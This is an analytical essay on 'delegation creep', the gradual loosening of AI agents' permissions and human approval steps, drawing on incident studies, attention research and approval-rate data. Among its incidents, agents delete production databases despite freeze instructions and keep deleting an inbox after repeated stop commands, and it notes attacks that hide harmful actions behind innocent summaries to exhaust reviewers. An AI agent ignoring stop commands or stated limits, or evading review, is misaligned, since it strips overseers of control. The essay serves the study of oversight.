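# Delegation creep: whether convenience, cost and competition erode the limits placed on AI agents

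## The limits on an AI agent and what it means for them to erode

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments. In most current agents, a large language model proposes an action in text, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. The deployer, the person or firm that puts the agent to work, decides what the agent may access and which actions need someone's approval first.

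Some writers, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, argue that these deployment choices limit what agents can do, however capable the models become, and so keep agents about as governable as earlier technologies. But others, including Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors, worry that competition takes away these choices. On this view, a firm that makes its agents wait for permission falls behind a rival that does not, so firms drop the limits one by one.

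### Agents and their autonomy

There is no agreed definition of an agent, as the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) acknowledges. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) produced the framework as guidance for organisations that deploy agents. The tool-based definition above follows Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models. This definition is practical because a researcher can count tool calls, which are a model's individual requests to use a tool. OpenAI's *A business leader’s guide to working with agents* adds the condition that an agent operates "within guardrails set by humans". Under that definition, a system that had lost all its guardrails would no longer be an agent, which makes the definition awkward to use when studying whether guardrails last.

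IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Autonomy is how freely the agent decides what to do, which depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved. An agent can have a lot of one and little of the other. A research agent may plan its own work for hours but only be able to read public web pages, while an agent with access to a bank account may have to ask before every transfer.

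In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank AI systems by how control is divided between people and the system. A multi-step agent, near the top of the ranking, chooses which functions to use, when and how, but people still decide which functions exist. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code, and control passes to the system. They argue that the risk to people grows as users give up more control, and that developers should not build systems at the highest level.

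How much control a user gives up depends only partly on the model. Anthropic describes autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, which the model, the user and the product all shape. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, which draws on 695 publicly reported incidents. They found that what a person could see, stop or undo when an agent failed depended heavily on how the deployer had configured it, and that the same model could fail differently on the same task under different settings. Because their collection includes only reported failures, it can't show how often agents fail.

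### The limits a deployer can set

Tools are the most basic limit. An agent without a payment tool cannot pay anyone, however capable its model is. IMDA grades tools by reach, from a sandbox (a sealed environment where the agent cannot affect other systems), through a company's internal systems, to outside services. At each level it separates reading from writing. These distinctions are less clear for agents that operate an ordinary browser and desktop, because they can do whatever a person at the same machine could do. The vendor may also give the deployer little control over permissions. Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found no way to define permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode.

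A permission lets an agent use a given tool, access given data or take a given kind of action. Security engineers have long advised granting only the permissions a task needs, a principle they call least privilege. An agent that uses a person's account violates this principle, because it can access everything that person can. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which Amazon's Kiro agent was supposed to repair a software fault. It ran with the high-level permissions of one of the company's engineers and changed a live system without the sign-off from two people that such changes normally needed. A cloud service in mainland China went down for about thirteen hours as a result.

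Then there are approvals. An approval step is a point at which the agent must stop until a person allows the proposed action. IMDA describes four arrangements:

- a person reviews and approves every action;
- the agent asks at significant steps, such as any payment or any change to a database, and the person can take over at any time;
- the agent asks only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount;
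- the agent asks for nothing, and someone may audit its work afterwards.

Products also have settings for when an agent must ask for approval. An allow rule is a saved setting that lets the agent run a class of commands without asking again. In bypass mode, the agent never asks for approval. Under automated approval, software decides whether each proposed action may run. Allow rules can be broad or narrow. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a narrow approach in Conleash, a research system that reuses an earlier approval only for the same tool and within stated bounds on its inputs. Even a narrow rule can become unsuitable as the agent's tasks change.

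A deployer can also limit how long an agent runs, what may start it, how many steps it may take and how much it may spend. These limits rarely prevent a mistake, but they cap its size. That matters more for agents than for staff because, as *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* points out in comparing delegation to each, an agent can make thousands of changes before a person would finish one.

The last kind of limit concerns who watches the agent and who can stop it. An agent can act too fast for even an attentive supervisor to intervene. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, a Cursor coding agent deleted a production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. In another, an agent built on the OpenClaw software began deleting a Gmail inbox in bulk and continued despite repeated commands to stop.

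Any of these limits may be enforced by software or only stated in words. In July 2025 a company founder told Replit's coding agent to change nothing during a freeze, and the agent deleted his production database anyway. The freeze was an instruction to the model. If the agent had lacked credentials for the live database, the same mistake would have produced an error message. A deployer who stops blocking an agent's access and relies on an instruction instead has therefore loosened a limit, even if the written policy hasn't changed.

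Anthropic's study gives a rough idea of how common limits are. In a sample of about one million tool calls by its customers' agents, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic found that it often labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the 73% is best read as an upper bound. The data also come from only one provider, in late 2025 and early 2026.

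### A refund agent, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a web shop uses an agent to handle refund requests, and over about a year its owner loosens the agent's limits as follows.

| Stage | What the agent does | Limit that changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drafts a reply to each request; a clerk edits and sends it | None yet: the agent reads messages and writes drafts |
| 2 | Looks up the order and the delivery status before drafting | Data: read access to order records |
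| 3 | Sends routine replies itself | Approval: messages no longer wait for the clerk |
| 4 | Proposes a refund, and pays it when the clerk clicks "approve" | Tools: a payment tool |
| 5 | Pays refunds under $20 without asking | Approval: an allow rule |
| 6 | Pays refunds up to $200 without asking | Approval: a higher amount in the same rule |
| 7 | Works through the night; a supervisor reads the log in the morning | Watching and stopping: nobody is on duty |
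| 8 | Searches delivery records for late parcels and refunds customers who never complained | Running: a customer's request no longer has to start it |

Each change is small and has a sensible reason. Stages 5 and 6 differ by one number on a settings page, but the largest single mistake the program can make is ten times larger at stage 6. By stage 8, a program that once wrote drafts is spending the shop's money without being asked, though nobody deliberately decided that it should.

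The middle of the table is close to real practice. In a post on a Shopify developer forum, *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*, a developer asks how to make merchants comfortable with removing manual approval. The developer proposes a hard cap on each refund, an automatic pause and handover to a person after a run of errors, and a receipt for every action. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* is more cautious about refund size. According to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, the guide advises that agents pass high-risk decisions, such as large refunds, to a person, and it stresses human intervention early in a deployment.

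### Approval is one form of oversight

Oversight can remain even where the table shows approval disappearing. Oversight is any arrangement by which people can detect, stop or correct what an agent does. One such arrangement is a human in the loop, which strictly means a person who must approve each action. Others are live monitoring with a working stop button and a daily review of payments that the shop can still reverse.

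People can also approve an agent's actions without overseeing them much. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions under different permission schemes. Participants had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overreached. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, and it warns against rules that demand approval of every action. Anthropic sells agents and has an interest in that conclusion, but IMDA, which does not sell them, also considers continuous human oversight of all agent work impractical at scale. IMDA recommends keeping approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and auditing whether the reviewers remain effective.

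So a count of vanished approval steps does not measure lost protection.

### Delegation creep and how to recognise it

Delegation creep is the gradual widening of an agent's permissions and removal of approval steps without a matching fall in risk. *Why do we keep handing more decisions to AI?*, a page from the behavioural-science consultancy The Decision Lab, uses the term for a bias that leads people and organisations to steadily expand what they let automated systems do. Here the term describes only the pattern, because calling it a bias would assume a cause. A shop owner may raise an agent's refund limit out of misplaced trust, but also because clerks are expensive or because a competitor pays refunds in a minute.

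Delegation creep is related to an older concept, "function creep", in which a system spreads beyond its original purpose, as when a database built for one use comes to serve another. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity", and observes that people use the term to criticise. An essay from the AI Now Institute argues that such changes shouldn't be treated as exceptions, because algorithmic systems are made to take on new functions and normally do. Delegation creep is also gradual, but it expands a system's authority and not necessarily its purpose. The refund agent, for example, has the same job from stage 1 to stage 7. The nearest category in Wang and colleagues' incident study is "overextension of delegated authority", where permissions granted for one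 purpose gradually extend into broader activities. That category also includes cases like Kiro's, in which access carried over by default.

Two other changes look the same as creep on a settings page. Warranted widening gives an agent more freedom where measured reliability or reversibility justifies it. Substitution replaces a human check with another safeguard, such as a sandbox, a software check or later review; the forum developer's cap, pause and receipts are an attempt at it. A change is creep, rather than either of these, if expected harm per unit of work rose when the limit was removed.

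For the refund agent the unit of work is one refund. Let *p* be the chance that the agent proposes a wrong payment, *c* the share of wrong payments that some check catches in time, and *L* the average loss from one that gets through. Expected harm per refund is then

*h* = *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L*

With invented figures for refunds under $20, the move from stage 4 to stage 5 could go in several ways.

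| Situation | *p* | *c* | *L* | *h* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk approves each refund | 4% | 50% | $15 | $0.30 | Starting point |
| Approval removed, nothing else changes | 4% | 0% | $15 | $0.60 | Creep |
| Approval removed after measured errors fall | 1% | 0% | $15 | $0.15 | Warranted widening |
| Approval removed for store credit the shop can mostly cancel | 4% | 0% | $5 | $0.20 | Warranted widening |
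| Software check against delivery records replaces the clerk | 4% | 60% | $15 | $0.24 | Substitution |

Two of these quantities are central to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026). The paper's call for trust in an agent to match its true capabilities concerns *p*. Its call for stricter controls on irreversible tasks, such as a financial trade or an email to an outsider, concerns *L*.

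Ordinary users do respond to an agent's performance. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found them significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent had made a mistake. But reacting to the mistakes they happen to see is far from measuring how often the agent errs. If an agent errs once in 500 refunds, a clerk who checks 50 will see no errors about nine times in ten, and will have learned little about whether the true rate is one in 500 or one in 200.

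The calculation is simple, but its inputs are hard to determine. Harm has to include the shop's own losses and losses to other people, such as a customer wrongly refused. It also has to include rare failures in which one fault repeats across thousands of payments overnight, which may account for most of the average harm even if none has ever occurred. Dividing by units of work keeps growth from looking like erosion, though a shop that handles ten times as many refunds at the same *h* still loses ten times as much. Without any measurements, one can say only that the change might be creep.

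The test also applies when no setting changes. Suppose the clerk at stage 4 gradually stops reading and clicks "approve" on everything. Then *c* falls from 50% to zero and *h* doubles to $0.60, even though the approval step is still in place. Deleting the step afterwards would change neither figure, because the clerk was already approving everything.

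## Why people stop checking what they are asked to approve

A clerk who approves every refund without reading the request has learned from experience that nearly all of the agent's requests are harmless, so reading them takes time and rarely changes the decision. Approving also brings an immediate reward, because the agent goes back to work, while refusing leaves the person with a stalled task and the job of explaining what the agent should do instead. After a few dozen requests, people start to recognise the prompt by its look and stop reading it. This is unsafe because dangerous requests appear in the same box with the same button. The damage from approving one may surface only days later, too late for the person to learn anything from that click.

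Psychologists use the term "automation complacency" when people check a machine less because they have found it usually right. Agent developers more often speak of "approval fatigue", which both Perplexity and Anthropic regard as a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). This term suggests a different cause, since tired people check less whether or not they trust the machine. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure, and the paper warns that this may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. So a vendor can't conclude that a customer has judged a kind of action safe just because the customer has approved it fifty times.

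### Reliable machines and rare targets

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports a classic aviation experiment on complacency. In four half-hour sessions on a PC flight simulation, 40 people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The researchers measured how well participants noticed malfunctions the routine missed. In some conditions the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. In others its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people working with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than people working with the variable one.

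When monitoring was their only task, the drop in detection disappeared and people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. When they had other work to do, they paid less attention to the machine once its behaviour became predictable. A programmer who approves an agent's commands in the middle of a project is in a similar position, except that an approval prompt interrupts the work and requires an answer, which the simulator's failures did not. Experience may not help much. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports complacency in experts as well as novices, and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it.

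People also miss rare things when no machine is helping them. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked observers to look for targets in cluttered pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. The observers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and his co-authors suggested that each correct "nothing here" encourages people to end the next search a little sooner, until they give up before they would normally have found the target.

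Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suggested instead that people often see a rare target but have already pressed the key for the usual answer. They had 20 young adults look for a tool among photographs of toys, fruit, clothes and birds, and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer. Without that key, people missed 10% of tools when tools appeared in half the pictures and 31% when they appeared in 2%. With it, they missed 4% and 10%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in so small a group. If approval prompts worked the same way, a few seconds in which to take back a click would prevent many mistakes. But in later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, people still missed more targets when targets were rare, even when they could correct their answers, so a brief undo option is probably not enough.

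A newer explanation is that people's minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search 1,420 times for a letter T among Ls, and asked them after a quarter of the searches whether they had been thinking about the task. Mind wandering accounted for most of the rare-target effect in most of the analyses. This fits the simulator study's finding about predictable machines, though here the participants reported on their own attention.

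The evidence from professionals is mixed. Mammographers missed 30% of cancers when cases were as rare as they are in a clinic, and 12% of the same cancers when cases were common, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a report on work by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe. But Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology study which found that rarity did not significantly affect accuracy. They point out that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, whereas their own participants took under three seconds per picture. Someone approving an AI agent's commands works at a pace much closer to that of the participants.

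The variety of possible dangers also makes each one easier to miss. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An agent can do damage in many ways, such as deleting a backup, publishing a password or disabling a log. Even if one request in a hundred were dangerous, each particular danger would be much rarer.

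### Fading skill and shifting standards

These experiments lasted minutes or hours, but over months and years, people who supervise automation can also lose the ability to judge it. Bainbridge (1983) made this argument about chemical plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation*. Engineers automate a process because the machine controls it better than the operator does, then ask the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But physical skills deteriorate without use, and people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. When the operator has to step in, something unusual has gone wrong, so the job requires more skill than it did before automation, and the operator has had less practice.

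Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer makes decisions faster and from more information than a person can, operators can't check each decision as it happens. They can at best judge whether the results look acceptable. She also worried that the first automated plants were relying on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

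The same could happen to programmers whose agents write most of the code. They might read a command carefully and still not recognise that it is dangerous. That would lower *c*, the share of wrong actions that a check catches, and paying more attention would not raise it again.

Standards can also slip when reviewers are paying attention. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the phrase "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of NASA before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. Engineers had repeatedly found damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, which the design did not allow for. The shuttle had returned safely each time, and they came to classify the damage as an acceptable risk. Every successful flight widened the range of damage that the next review would accept. On Vaughan's account, the engineers examined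 the damage closely and followed their organisation's procedures.

Something similar could happen with agents. Several participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed inside the allowed workspace but did more than they were asked. If the extra changes keep proving harmless, a team may come to expect them and stop objecting. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that keeping reviewers alert would not be enough. A team would also need to decide in advance what it will not accept, and keep to that after a run of good outcomes.

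### A dangerous command planted among routine ones

The most direct evidence about agent approvals comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and auto mode is its automated approval feature. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one ordinary permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

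The testers rejected the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers rejected 6 that auto mode would have allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
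| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode caught 937 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of the 116 it let through. Together they caught 943, or 89.6%, so adding a person to auto mode raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point. If the testers had caught auto mode's misses at the same rate as dangerous commands in general, they would have caught about 16. They did worse where a second check would have been most useful, perhaps because some commands were hard for anyone to recognise as dangerous.

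Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session rejected it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if attention falls with repetition. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. If the testers who got through 50 prompts were also the ones who clicked quickly, part of the gap would come from differences between testers rather than from fatigue.

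Repetition also adds less danger than the fall from 17% to 5% suggests. In the formula for the refund agent, expected harm is proportional to 1 − *c*, the share of wrong actions that get through. That share rose from about 83% to about 95% in this study, which would increase expected harm by roughly 14%. Most testers approved a clearly dangerous command while they were still fresh, so shorter sessions alone would not have fixed the problem.

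One reason to be careful with these numbers is that Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had no data to lose, which probably made them less careful than an engineer working on a live database. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The result is best read as an estimate of how well people do when they click through prompts on work they have little stake in.

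Anthropic wrote in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every action carefully. In both posts, the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to infrastructure themselves. It therefore still relies on human attention for the most serious cases, even though its experiment gives little reason to expect that attention by default.

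### What makes a check hold attention

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this alone does not show that they are careless. If one prompt in 500 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.8%. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval before starting a task, according to Anthropic, so they evidently do read some of what they are asked to approve.

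Several differences could explain this. A plan arrives before the agent has done the work, so rejecting it wastes little. Users get fewer plans than commands. They may also reject a plan because they want the task done differently, even if they see no danger in it. We can't tell from Anthropic's two percentages which of these matters most, because plans and command prompts differ in all of these ways at once.

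*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares what agent products display when they ask for approval. It finds that plans and previews of file changes give the most information, but that most prompts show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The paper also examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt had not told them enough to make an informed decision. Some reports fall into both groups.

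But approving a plan does not determine everything the agent will do. In an incident Anthropic logged, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a codebase) from a remote server. A person can read "clean up old branches" in a plan and agree with it without expecting the agent to delete anything from the server. Plan approval gets people to think about the goal of the work, but another safeguard has to catch harmful commands as the agent carries it out.

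Asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and compares two hypothetical versions of a safeguard for the same coding agent, one that asks five times and one that asks hundreds of times. The first reviewer reads each request, but the second has stopped reading by the time a malicious request appears.

A small calculation shows when this happens. Suppose software picks out the riskiest actions for a person to review and lets the rest run. Let *s* be the share of dangerous actions that it picks out, *c₁* the share of those that a fresh reviewer catches, and *c₂* the share that a reviewer catches after approving everything up to that point. Asking selectively catches more if

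*s* × *c₁* > *c₂*

With the rates from Anthropic's study, *c₁* is about 17% and *c₂* about 5%, so *s* has to exceed 0.05 / 0.17, or about 29%. Late in a long session, software that flagged only a third of dangerous actions for review would therefore do better than asking about everything. But with a reviewer this inattentive, both arrangements would miss over 90% of dangerous actions. Reducing the number of prompts helps a lot only if people then read the ones that remain.

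Attackers can exploit the same weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to exhaust a reviewer with requests or to hide a harmful action behind an innocent-looking summary. When an attacker is involved, dangerous requests may not be rare, and the attacker will make them look as routine as possible.

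### Keeping the overseer capable

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) sums up these problems in the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer". It argues that current agent products weaken the abilities people need to supervise them. A user has to pursue a goal while also checking the agent's steps, following its plan and anticipating side effects, and the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. Over time, users delegate more of the thinking and become worse at judging the results. The paper calls on developers to give the human overseer's needs as much weight as the agent's capabilities.

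Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop that would make matters worse. Developers use human approval as a signal when they train and evaluate models, but a tired reviewer approves whatever reads smoothly. Even if no developer intends it, counting those approvals as successes will train models to produce confident summaries and simplified plans, which are easier to approve without thought.

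Their remedies fall into six groups:

- strategic friction, such as having users record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation;
- decision design, such as reserving approval for choices that need human judgement, or grouping related actions so that a person can review them together;
- behavioural monitoring, such as tracking how long reviews take, or planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them;
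- training and exercises, including regular work without AI help;
- breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts;
- role design, which keeps the reviewer separate from anyone who benefits from approval and removes targets that reward speed.

Research on visual search gives some indication of which of these might work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several measures that failed to remove the rare-target effect, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of the display a person had not yet looked at. Only slowing people down may therefore achieve little. Asking them to state their own judgement is more promising, but if the question appears at every approval, they may learn to answer it as automatically as Bainbridge's operators filled in their logs.

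Planted errors have better support. Becker and colleagues mixed 50 extra searches, each with a target and feedback afterwards, into 250 ordinary ones, and people then found more of the real targets. Airport security similarly projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags and tells screeners afterwards that the image was a test. But the benefit in Becker's study depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones, which is a problem when an agent can fail in ways nobody has thought of. The planted targets also tripled the total number of targets in the task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did no better than having two people screen each scan. Bainbridge had also warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures would make operators distrust it, though telling reviewers straight away which errors were planted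 might avoid that.

Review times could be a misleading measure of attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that falling review times, with approval rates unchanged, may indicate waning attention. But Dewis and colleagues found that people whose minds were wandering took longer to decide that no target was present. A monitor that flags fast reviews would catch people who click through prompts but could miss those whose minds are wandering. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks of monitoring, including that employers could use the data to judge workers' performance.

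The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions partway through a running plan. The older finding that practice does not cure complacency supports this reply. The paper's claim that supervision causes a lasting loss of ability has weaker support, since it rests partly on self-reports and on early studies of other uses of AI, such as essay writing. A study that followed the same overseers for months would test the claim more directly.

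Better explanations and logs help, according to the paper, but they may not solve the problem, because explanations also take attention to read and users may trust an agent more simply because it explained itself. The paper also acknowledges that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. People already impatient with approval prompts may not welcome a product that adds questions, planted errors and enforced breaks.

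## What an approval step costs and when a firm drops it

Planted errors and enforced breaks might make reviewers more careful, but they would also make approval more expensive. Approval already costs money because someone has to stop other work to read each request, and the agent usually waits for an answer. A firm deciding whether to keep an approval step can compare that cost with the damage the step prevents.

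### When a check pays for itself

Keeping the check pays for the firm if

*d* × *p* × *s* × *L* > *c*

where

- *d* is the detection rate, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops;
- *p* is the chance that a given action is harmful;
- *s* is the share of the loss that falls on the firm;
- *L* is the loss from a harmful action that goes through;
- *c* is the cost of one review, including the delay.

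The letters *c* and *s* had other meanings in the earlier formulas, and *d* now stands for the catch rate. The product *s* × *L* is the internalised harm, the part of the damage that the firm pays for. For example, if an agent leaks a customer database, the firm may lose business and pay a fine, but its customers suffer the fraud that follows.

Suppose that one action in 10,000 is harmful, that each harmful action does $50,000 of damage, and that a review costs $0.50, or about 20 seconds of an engineer's time at $90 an hour. These figures are invented. Without review, the expected damage is $5 per action. The table uses the detection rates of Anthropic's testers, which were 13.6% overall and about 5% after 50 prompts.

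| Situation | *d* | *s* | Worth to the firm | Worth to society | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reviewer, firm bears the whole loss | 13.6% | 1 | $0.68 | $0.68 | Keep |
| Tired reviewer, firm bears the whole loss | 5% | 1 | $0.25 | $0.25 | Drop |
| Average reviewer, firm bears half the loss | 13.6% | ½ | $0.34 | $0.68 | Drop |

Both removals are creep under the test used for the refund agent, because expected harm per action rises to $5, from $4.75 with the tired reviewer and from $4.32 with the average one. Dropping the tired reviewer saves $0.50 and adds $0.25 of harm, so even someone who counted everybody's losses would accept it if no better check were available. Dropping the average reviewer is worse, because the firm that bears half the loss saves the same $0.50 but adds $0.68 of harm. Other people pay $0.34 of that, and society ends up $0.18 worse off per action.

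A more reliable agent also makes the check less valuable. If *p* halves to one in 20,000, an average reviewer is worth only $0.34 even to a firm that bears the whole loss, so the firm drops the check. Expected harm still falls, from $4.32 to $2.50 per action, which makes this warranted widening. But it is hard to know that *p* has halved. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in 20,000, the firm would have to examine about 60,000 actions properly and find none harmful. The firm can calculate the cost of review from its timesheets but has to guess at most of the harm that review prevents, so a manager looking for savings will probably give more weight to the cost.

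### Why faster agents raise the pressure

Suppose an agent works for 60 minutes on a job and a person then reviews the result for 10. Removing the review cuts the job from 70 minutes to 60, which makes it about 1.17 times as fast. If the agent becomes ten times as fast, the job takes 6 minutes of work and 10 of review, and removing the review makes it about 2.7 times as fast.

The review takes ten minutes in both cases, but it delays more work when the agent is fast. In an eight-hour day, the slow agent finishes about 7 jobs with review and 8 without, while the fast one finishes 30 with review and 80 without. So *c* rises even though the reviewer's wage and speed stay the same.

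Vorwerck (2026) writes in *Running auto mode in production*, a post for Anthropic about three of its customers, that approving every command becomes the bottleneck when coding agent sessions last for hours or run in parallel. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, usually runs three or four sessions at once. He or she has also left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., which would be impossible if the agent stopped to ask about each command.

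Human work also seems to limit how much firms gain from faster agents. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers who used the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, saved 180% more changes to their code. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that users can install.

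Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing and coordinating. The central quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. At zero, a stage needs the two in fixed proportions. Above one, plentiful code could largely make up for scarce human effort. They estimate a value of 0.25, which means that it mostly can't. At that value, even an unlimited supply of code multiplies the next stage's output by at most

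(1 − *θ*)^(−1/3)

where *θ* measures how strongly that output responds to a little more code. If *θ* were one half, the limit would be 1.26, a gain of 26%. In the same model, the possible gain becomes unlimited once AI output needs no human review at any stage, so a firm that has already made coding very fast has a strong reason to look at review next.

Approval steps don't account for all of the difference between 180% and 30%, though. The later stages also require people to do design work and decide what to release, which they would still have to do without review. Demirer and colleagues found that new apps became more common in app stores without any rise in total use, and faster approval would not help an app that nobody wants. Their model also assumes that unreviewed AI output is worthless, although firms can release it without review.

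### What happened to review when output doubled

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase that colleagues can inspect before someone merges it into the main version. When an agent writes the change, that review is an approval step. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

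The company reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. Review changed as follows.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of people reviewing | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
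| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

People were still reviewing more pull requests than before. The share they reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, but total volume grew so much that the number they reviewed was about 2.4 times as high. The number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment, which about doubled for the median reviewer, while reviews with a comment stayed at around three a month.

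He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by sending work around human review, not by reviewing faster. Among pull requests that a person commented on, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first change to merge in 2026, compared with about 63 before volume surged. The figure for all pull requests improved because fewer of them went through human review. Late in the period, the company began letting AI reviewers approve some changes automatically.

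Whether this was creep depends on what happened to expected harm, and the evidence on that is thin. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers made more bug fixes after AI-written changes, but they also added more new features, by nearly the same margin, so they seem to have been busier overall rather than spending a larger share of their work on repairs. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The measures would also miss rare disasters. If one pull request in 10,000 were seriously harmful, the data set would contain about 20 of them, too few to affect the overall rates.

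It also depends on how good the automated reviewers were. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 open-source changes that each contained a bug people had later confirmed. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before the company's records end, identified 47.7% of the bugs in its top five comments. By July 2026, the best reviewer found 71.9% of the bugs, and 64.2% of those that people had discovered only after merging. A reviewer that good could reasonably replace a colleague who approves without comment. But scores fell by up to 25.5% on private company code, where recognising a bug more often requires knowing the rest of the project.

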